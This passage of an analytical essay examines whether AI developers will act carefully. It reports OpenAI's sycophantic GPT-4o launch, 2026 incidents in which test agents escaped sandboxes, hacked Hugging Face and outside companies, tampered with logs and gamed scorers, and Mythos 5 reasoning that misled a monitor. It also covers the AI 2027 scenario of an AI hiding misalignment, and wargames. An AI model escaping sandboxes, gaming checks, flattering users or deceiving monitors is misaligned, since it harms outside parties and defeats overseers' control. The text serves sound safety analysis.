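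Redwood mainly replies that a company that can't keep graders from seeing the chain of thought may also fail, with future models, at similar tasks that matter more. It might accidentally train a model on situations that resemble its safety tests, so that the model learns to recognise the tests. It might leave a small part of a model's activity unmonitored, and a capable model might find the gap. Such errors are hard to notice because training tends to make a model look good whether or not anything has gone wrong. Redwood expects them to become more common as companies hand more of the work to AI systems, which mostly optimise for whatever someone might check.

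In OpenAI's case, Redwood Research also examined whether the evidence of harmlessness was good enough. It concluded that OpenAI's tests removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The tests make a large effect on monitorability unlikely but could have missed a small effect on something important.

Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader had penalised only those attempts. The model could have learned to stop mentioning the desire while still having it. The rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score would have looked the same. A monitor would probably still catch the model if it tried to do something harmful, but OpenAI would have lost its best evidence that the model had a dangerous goal. Redwood tentatively estimates a 3% chance that the training suppressed concerning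 statements of this kind.

OpenAI's comparison of graders wasn't sensitive enough to rule this out. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions have slightly different wording, so an effect on 1% of scores could easily go unnoticed. Redwood guesses that the whole training run may have used ten trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. If seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores in the affected 1.5% of the run, the amount of training that put pressure on the chain of thought would be

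10¹³ × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens.

That could be more than researchers have used in almost any study of how quickly such training damages monitorability. The size of the run is commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't do the calculation properly. OpenAI's experiments help, but they measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds. A model might need much more or much less training to learn to stop mentioning its goals.

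Redwood found OpenAI's account persuasive overall, but not for a reader who suspects the company of publishing only favourable results. Redwood also warns against focusing too much on accidental grading, because a model's reasoning can become unreliable in other ways. For example, when training rewards a model for answers that look good, the model may start to make its reasoning look good as well. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't think the accidental grading is the main reason.

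### A launch that testers had doubts about

These technical errors could all happen without anyone making a bad decision about a known fault. But before OpenAI launched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, some people had noticed that something was wrong. The update made the model, which ran in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

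OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process didn't test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Like the engineers before the *Challenger* launch, the testers had doubts but no numbers to support them. OpenAI launched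 the update anyway, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The trial with users was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of their interests would have looked like a success in the trial. The testers' impressions were less precise but more independent of the training, so OpenAI should have given them more weight.

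OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It could correct the mistake quickly because the fault was easy to see and the model did nothing to prevent its replacement. An AGI's faults might be harder to see, and it might try to prevent its replacement.

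The missing test was a failure of the fourth condition. The decision to launch is harder to classify. On OpenAI's account, the people in charge misread the evidence and didn't believe that the testers had found a serious problem, which would be a failure of the first condition. If they had believed the testers and launched anyway to avoid a delay, it would have been a failure of the second. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that this happened, but a company would be more likely to admit to misreading evidence than to ignoring a problem it knew about.

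OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is an expert's impression and the measurements look good. That rule will sometimes delay a sound model. In April 2025 it would have briefly delayed one update, but a developer close to AGI could lose much of its lead by following it.

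## Agents that attacked outside systems, and what failed inside the companies

The flattering version of GPT-4o reached only OpenAI's own users, and OpenAI could withdraw it within days. In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Both companies published long accounts of what happened, which give outsiders an unusually good view of what the companies had assumed, who was supposed to notice trouble and how long they took.

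### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. It ran many copies of them as agents, which work through long tasks with software tools. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the safeguards against hacking that it uses in its products. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access.

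OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the agents made contact with each other. They misused an internal software-installation service to reach the internet and to post notes, tools and login credentials for one another. Many were trying to cheat on the test, and they reasoned that the solutions might be on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on dozens of its servers and copied four of its private code repositories.

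METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days to find out why the agents had behaved like this (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents used the message board, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Within four hours, the agents had a general method of cheating on the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

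None of this could have raised their scores. Some agents had read that a correct answer would count only if they found it in the intended way, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's scorer didn't check how answers were found. OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped working on their tasks and begun to gain access and collect information and credentials that might help the group. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's worst case starts in a similar way.

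OpenAI calls the attack an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Each of these was fairly ordinary on its own, even if the combination was rare. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The training also rewarded some cheating, which became more common as training continued.

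### Warnings inside OpenAI

The agents had started leaving each other notes on 12 May, during training. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and others in an unrelated experiment had used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed several cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test in which agents were using the software service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and responders discovered that someone had taken it over with administrator rights. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the route it had found and told the software's maker. It restarted its hacking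 tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by the next day.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the crash didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. But the team in May and the responders in June had both seen it and noticed the danger. Their knowledge didn't reach the leaders who needed it, which is a failure of organisational competence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response.

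A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the alert may have looked like a sign that the test was working. That may help explain the advice on 27 June. NASA's engineers had a similar problem with the shuttle's many anomalies. A high-reliability organisation would still have looked more closely at the alert, which mattered because the agents were hacking the wrong target.

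The missed warning in May also affected the research model's training. OpenAI was still training the model while agents could use the message board and the internet, and serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs. If OpenAI had stopped the run in May, it would have closed the security gap and kept the model from learning to exploit such gaps.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own systems, where agents gained administrator control of a research cluster that same day. OpenAI found credentials for Hugging Face among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental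 attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible through this request, because Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials in response to the attack.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. On 23 July Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. By 24 July it had found three, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth that the search had missed.

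The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environments. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, they did. The models then attacked real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with the same name. It attacked the company in four separate runs, downloading user data and deleting records.
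- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. One of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped when it realised that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

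Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Someone with a security mindset would have asked what would happen if the configuration was wrong. The instruction to the models also depended on the configuration being right, because it told them they had no internet access instead of telling them not to use the internet. When they did have access, the false statement gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of the test.

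All four incidents happened between January and July, in environments from the same supplier. A shared supplier can spread one fault to any number of models, or to several developers. Suppose four developers each use a different supplier, and each supplier has an independent 10% chance of leaving its test environment connected to the internet. The chance that all four developers have the fault is 0.01%, but it rises to 10% if they share one supplier. Developers save money and get better tests by sharing a specialist supplier, but they then need to check its work themselves.

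A correct configuration wouldn't have prevented every such incident. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

### How long discovery took

| Incident | When it happened | Company discovered it | Company told those affected | Company told the public |
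|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Three break-ins by Anthropic's models | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

OpenAI and Anthropic acted quickly once they knew about the attacks, but they took between nine days and about seven months to find out. OpenAI found out from a monitoring alert and information from Hugging Face. Anthropic looked for attacks by its own models because OpenAI had disclosed its failure. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models had attacked hadn't noticed either, so those break-ins might have stayed hidden much longer without OpenAI's disclosure.

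Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 10% of the runs would have had about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of including at least one of the six, and a 1% sample only about a 6% chance. The reviewer would then have had to recognise the incident in the record.

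Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that the company ran after the fourth incident. The search covered 481 million records, including many from training, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a simpler filter had flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic did not have many more undetected break-ins, although the reviewer was another of its own models.

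### From an operational failure to an alignment failure

On 30 July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. Anthropic reasoned that the models attacked real systems because they believed what they had been told about the test. It was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

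By 31 August Anthropic had added two alignment faults to its diagnosis, and on 9 September it withdrew the original diagnosis. It had inferred the models' beliefs from what they wrote, and now considered that a mistake. In its September assessment, Anthropic blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task.

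Much of the evidence comes from experiments with Mythos 5, which had repeatedly written that the internet was a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, but during the attack the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real. This suggests the model could interpret the evidence correctly but didn't do so during the task.

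Anthropic also replayed the point at which the model was about to commit to publishing the package, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. An explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route, though in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

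When Anthropic replayed the research model's run, the model usually continued the attack. It may have stopped the first time by luck, so its stopping looked less hopeful than it had in July.

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and that could not be solved within its limits. One of the company's monitors would probably have missed the worst incident even while reading every step. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Keeping graders away from a model's chain of thought is therefore not enough to make that reasoning a reliable warning, because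 it can still mislead a monitor that reads it.

OpenAI's description of its incident also changed. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) presented the attack as a security incident. By late August the company considered it a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Both companies' first explanations focused on the model's surroundings, which engineers understand better than the model itself and can fix sooner.

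### Two versions of Mythos 5

Anthropic traced part of the problem to a choice it made while training Mythos 5. It had built a few RL environments to teach models appropriate limits. In some of them, the task is impossible, and the model earns its reward only by accepting this and not trying to get round the obstacle.

Anthropic trained one version of the model with these environments and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the range the company had seen between previous training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

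It now calls removing the environments a mistake caused by imperfect information. In a later experiment, a version trained with a wider set of these environments averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

This is one of the clearest public examples of a developer declining to accept an alignment tax, in this case a less usable product. Anthropic had some reason to leave the environments out, because they were early versions and there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy. But the evidence about safety was ambiguous, and Anthropic based its decision on usability. Under the rule behind a safety case, it would have had to show that leaving out the environments was safe. The company promises not to accept such a compromise for more powerful models, where the commercial gain from usability could be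 larger.

### What the companies repaired

Some of Anthropic's repairs began before the break-ins came to light. By spring it was producing RL environments faster than it could check them, and partly for that reason it froze changes to them in April. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using for faults such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and it put each one back into use only after fixing it.

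An experiment suggests that this was worth doing. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating had worked or could work, then placed it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight released models ever did. Training on many faulty environments can therefore produce a model that attacks outsiders to complete a task, though the simulation was much easier than the real attack.

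The checks still depended on people. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. OpenAI's staff had made the same kind of error on 27 June.

Anthropic reassigned product engineers to security that spring, and they and their new colleagues made it harder for an agent to get out of the company's own computers or for an intruder to get in. They missed testing, especially testing by outside companies. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the sandbox is sealed, make sure the task is solvable, tell the model what it may not touch, and monitor the test as it runs.

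OpenAI's most useful fix may be a new rule for alerts. Its monitors now read frontier models' chains of thought during training and testing as well as during ordinary coding work, and they are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing is now the default, whereas on 27 June the people on call apparently needed a reason to stop the test.

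OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from this attack, so they should be better at detecting it than at detecting the next one. There may also be less time to respond in future. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers about eleven and a half hours after they first extracted secrets from them. Agents that worked ten times as fast would take about 70 minutes, and the new rule allows an hour for the response.

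### What outside investigators could see

The independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered the agents much better than it covered OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the signs in May, the advice on 27 June, the response to the crash and the eventual discovery. Almost everything outsiders know about these comes from OpenAI. Its report concentrates on technical lessons, and a separate review of its procedures is still under way.

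A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the NTSB, the American board that investigates transport accidents. METR has also asked for more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

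Anthropic agreed to broader terms for an investigation of its four incidents. METR may examine records from other periods and talk to employees, who are free to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. The prospect of an outsider checking seems to make the company search more thoroughly. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident while collecting records for METR, before the investigation started. In 2025, METR's questions had led Anthropic to discover how extensively it had accidentally graded chains of thought.

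METR's other reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 dealt with different questions, and their terms varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. The investigators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) saw much more, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR was able to tell readers about the removal.

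In a third review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Independent judgement is useful because a developer that judges its own thresholds can pass one without noticing or admitting it.

Evaluators also have limits. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's researchers closer access to its systems in October. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that six people can't audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

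METR also has to protect what it learns. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator with inside access to several developers could become a weakness they all share, as a shared tester could.

### Whether quick repairs are enough

The optimistic reading of these events is that companies learn quickly from failures they survive, which is how Wildavsky thought people discover what is safe. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests within two days, and a month later both companies had better monitors and stricter rules. Anthropic's newer models also behave better in some replays. Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in 59% of runs of one simulation, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, never did.

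But some repairs dealt mainly with the most recent failure. After the crash in early July, OpenAI closed the route that its agents had used, and they soon found another. OpenAI then rebuilt much of its security, but on 20 September a model escaped onto the internet again. Anthropic's models have also improved unevenly. In a simulated capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, but the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did so in only 21% and 22%. Anthropic warns that such rates depend heavily on how it built the simulation.

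The models' behavior also made the investigations easier. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the scorer and made little effort to deceive people. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of its four incidents. Both companies could therefore reconstruct what had happened largely from the models' own records. A stronger system that hid its actions could do more damage and leave its developer less evidence to learn from.

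The failures that matter most for AGI are the ones the companies' checks missed. Anthropic's audits didn't reveal how Mythos 5 would behave in a situation nobody had thought to test, and the model's mistaken reasoning was enough to mislead a monitor. The first AGI may face its most important test in such a situation. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. If she is right, developers can't count on another survivable failure to reveal what their checks still miss.

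## Forecasts, scenarios and simulation games

The break-ins of 2026 involved models short of AGI, but several people who work on AI safety have tried to describe directly how the first AGI developer might behave. Some sort possible developers into types, some write detailed scenarios, and some run games in which people play the companies. Most of these attempts are more informative about what a careful or careless developer would do than about which kind is likelier to come first.

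### From careful developers to careless ones

Shlegeris, in *Ten people on the inside* (2025), describes four situations that an AI developer could be in. He works at Redwood Research.

- In the "safety case" regime, the developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if they try fairly hard to get round its safeguards.
- A rushed, reasonable developer takes the danger seriously but is in too much of a hurry to apply precautions carefully.
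- A rushed, unreasonable developer is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- A developer in an existential war doesn't care whether AI takes over or its enemy wins.

The second developer lacks time, while the third lacks both willingness and competence. The fourth, like a team with an enmity of 1 in Armstrong's race model, sees a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

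Shlegeris thinks competition will probably keep developers from meeting the first standard, but he puts no probabilities on the four regimes. The table leaves out war and uses invented probabilities to show how the risk could divide between the other three.

| Regime | Probability of the regime | Risk of AI takeover in it | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | 20% | 2% | 0.4 points |
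| Rushed, reasonable | 40% | 15% | 6 points |
| Rushed, unreasonable | 40% | 40% | 16 points |
| All three | 100% | | 22.4 points |

On these numbers, more than 98% of the risk comes from developers that are hurried or unwilling. If the careful regime had a probability of 60% and the other two had 20% each, the total risk would fall to 12.2 points, but hurried or unwilling developers would still account for about nine-tenths of it. In the original table, cutting the risk in the worst regime from 40% to 30% would lower the total by 4 points, ten times as much as eliminating the careful developer's risk.

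Shlegeris similarly argues that safety researchers plan too much for a responsible developer with a substantial lead. The argument depends on care greatly reducing the risk. If alignment were so hard that every regime carried a 40% risk, the careful regime, which has a one-fifth probability, would contribute a fifth of the total risk.

### Ten worried employees

Shlegeris describes one version of the third regime in detail. In it, ten people at the company are very concerned about misalignment. The company occasionally talks about the risks of AGI but doesn't take misalignment very seriously. It lets employees start their own projects, so the ten can introduce safety measures as long as the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to fire them. Their measures must use little computing power, since they might have 3% of the company's total, and colleagues will undo any that slow their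 work.

He thinks ten thoughtful people could still reduce the danger substantially, for instance by collecting concrete evidence of risk to change their colleagues' minds and by using safety research from outside the company. He suggests that if the careless company is the clear leader, more responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on research it can adopt.

*Ten people on the inside* assumes that the company as a whole has very little competence but that the ten have a lot. Several people who replied to it doubted that the ten would achieve much under these conditions. One, drawing on experience at Google, objected that almost no useful safety measure leaves everyone else's work unchanged, since even asking colleagues for information takes up their time. He also thought the scenario's figure of 3% of the computing power was too high. Ten people out of a thousand researchers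 are 1% of the staff, and a safety team would get less per person than the teams building new capabilities, so he guessed 0.3%, though he thought the ten could do useful work with that.

Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised in 2023 for aligning superintelligence, and doubted that a careless company would devote that much to work it didn't value. The lower guess seems more realistic.

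Another difficulty, commenters pointed out, is that information spreads poorly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people, even if nobody is hiding anything. OpenAI's staff noticed its agents' message board in May 2026, but the leaders who handled the crash in July still didn't know about it. A company could also deliberately restrict its AGI project to a small trusted group once AI systems did most of the work, and the ten might then never hear about important decisions.

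### A careful company in the lead

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagines a company called Magma in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?* (2022). Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. It has between six months and two years to take special precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system.

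If Magma goes ahead, its own system may be misaligned, but if it holds back, someone less careful may build a misaligned system. Karnofsky thinks Magma should use its time to work on alignment and security, share what it learns about safety, and seek agreements or even mergers with competitors to reduce the pressure to race.

When he develops the scenario further, Karnofsky assumes that Magma both intends a good outcome and does what it can to achieve one. He chose this optimistic assumption to explore what a good company could do. Because the scenario assumes that Magma has the willingness, time and competence that a real company might lack, it can't show how likely a company is to have them.

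The "Plan C" scenario in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that a responsible company leads and that its leaders will accept large sacrifices to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months. Companies' own plans can contain similar assumptions. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists what Google's safety plan requires, including that somebody can tell which level of capability is dangerous, that tests will reveal dangerous capabilities, and that Google will later devote enough computing power to alignment. The first two are assumptions about competence, and the third is about willingness. Anthropic did not find Mythos 5's recklessness before release, which is a reason to doubt that tests always reveal what they should, although those tests were for bad behaviour rather than dangerous capabilities.

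In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Karnofsky lists "successful-but-careful AI projects" among four ways to reduce the risk, but he calls the idea highly controversial and notes that many of his readers expect such projects to do more harm than good.

Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he argued that some rivals would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit people who want to be at the frontier. But in the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, rivals slow down too if one company convincingly commits to more care. The difference may be that firms in the model know a disaster would hurt them, while Karnofsky has in mind people who may not care about the risks. His argument could still be right, though it also suits his employer by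 giving Anthropic a reason to keep going.

### The decision in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the leading AI developer, a fictional American company called OpenBrain, must choose whether to stop development. According to the summary that accompanies the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI agents have automated most of OpenBrain's research by mid-2027 and made progress ten times as fast. The agents help create Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher that appears to comply with its developers while working against them. China has stolen an earlier model, so stopping seems risky.

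A committee then has to decide whether to restrict Agent-4. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going and Agent-4 achieves its goals. To decide well, the committee has to believe the evidence and be willing to lose time to China. OpenBrain also has to be competent enough to discover the misalignment, which Agent-4 is trying to hide.

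One objection to the slowdown ending is that a system as capable as Agent-4 would talk the committee out of restricting it. One of the scenario's authors called this a good objection, but replied that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at corporate politics, and that the committee might decide out of Agent-4's sight. He accepted that readers who found this unconvincing could treat the slowdown ending as less plausible. A company that waits until it has a superhuman system to decide how to respond to warning signs may therefore no longer be able to decide freely.

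The authors wrote the two endings of *AI 2027* differently, which also affects what each can show. They describe the scenario as the result of repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming at any particular ending. For the slowdown, they instead tried to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation, which they found harder. The race ending is therefore closer to their forecast of what the company would do, and the slowdown shows what they thought it would take to avoid that, though they recommend neither.

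Some of the scenario has come true. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by an open admirer of the forecasters, credits them with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. But OpenBrain dominates the American race in the original scenario, and the team noted at the start of 2026 that several companies were competing for the lead. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only one month behind.

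That change makes the careful choice much harder, because a one-month lead leaves little room for a slowdown of several months like the one in Plan C. The successful prediction about coding agents is also poor evidence about what the committee would decide, because forecasting technology and forecasting executives' decisions are different skills. OpenAI's 11-day pause after a model escaped in September 2026 shows that a company can stop when its system misbehaves, but OpenAI had to give up far less than OpenBrain would.

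Plan A, published in July 2026, sets out a hoped-for future rather than another prediction. People who campaign for slower development often expect a worse one. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, who co-wrote a report that month calling for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, as saying the world was on track for a "really scary status quo". The report favours spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade rather than a single year.

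### What players did in 43 games

In the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, players make the decisions that a scenario's writers would otherwise make. Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. The teams choose policies and divide their research between projects, some of which make AI safer, and they can keep these choices secret. When a team deploys one of the game's most advanced systems, which include AGI, the facilitator typically uses dice to help decide whether it is safe.

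*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. AI companies arranged four of them, and most of the others were for think tanks, universities, students and training courses. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. In at least ten, more than half the players already worked in these fields.

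When all research was public, the companies almost always began to race. They spent much of their time persuading governments that safety was important, but often neglected it themselves. Near the end, they put most of their research into reaching AGI, then rushed to add the missing safety work or tried to get governments to pay for it. They wanted to win, and each hoped others would share the cost of safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how many games involved companies cutting safety work.

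The simulation games give clearer evidence about the last decision, whether to deploy. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team a chance to delay, and no team delayed because of an imminent safety concern. If teams had a 10% chance of delaying each time, the chance of no delays in 40 independent games would be about 1.5%. Many of these players knew about AI risk before they started, so ignorance doesn't explain the result well.

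Players sometimes paused development before anyone reached AGI, which often prevented a catastrophe, as did effective cooperation between governments. Perhaps it is easier to stop before AGI is within reach than to leave a finished system unused. But the few agreements to slow down or build AGI jointly were fragile. The facilitator sometimes asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with significant research capacity chose to cheat. Cheating was harder when the players had put more work into verification. This is similar to Fudenberg and Koh's models, in which firms need to see each other stop.

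Games probably exaggerate recklessness. Teams often reached AGI on the final turn, when they had no later turn in which to benefit from delaying. A real company would still have customers and employees the next day, and its leaders could die in a disaster, while players only lose a game. Participants in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han also had only small personal stakes, and they often chose the unsafe option in a race.

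The game's designers also wanted to make players more aware of catastrophic risks. They made technical progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, and designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the results of players' actions and co-wrote the analysis. They had filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied partly on memory. The players came mostly from Europe and North America, and often from groups already interested in AI risk.

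In 2026, after these games were played, OpenAI held back a finished model and Anthropic delayed training its next one, both for safety reasons. No team did either at the end of a game. This suggests that companies are somewhat more careful than the games make them look, at least before AGI. The games are better evidence that knowing about the danger doesn't by itself make people stop when they are about to win.

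### Shared sources and untested forecasts

Several of these forecasts are pessimistic about hurried developers, but they are not independent of each other. Shlegeris developed many of his ideas in conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. Karnofsky drew heavily on conversations with Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman for his first Magma scenario, and took the company's name from Cotra. Shulman had co-written the race model with Armstrong and Bostrom, and Cotra and Greenblatt later investigated the attack on Hugging Face. *AI 2027* used wargames as one of its sources, so its agreement with such games is weaker confirmation than it looks.

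Suppose someone starts with even odds that the first AGI developer will be careless, and an expert is twice as likely to predict carelessness if the developer will be careless as if it will be careful. Five independent predictions of carelessness would raise the probability to 97%. If the other four experts had adopted the first one's view, it would rise to only 67%. The real forecasts fall between these cases, since the forecasters had different experience and could disagree with what they heard. People who expect developers to be careful may also have less reason to write long scenarios about AI risk, so the published ones are probably too pessimistic on average.

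A track record would help correct for this, but forecasts of developers' conduct hardly have one. Forecasters have done badly even on measurable questions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that in a 2022 tournament, experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI progress on questions that came due in 2024 and 2025. Nobody can score *AI 2027*'s two endings this way, because they don't come with probabilities.

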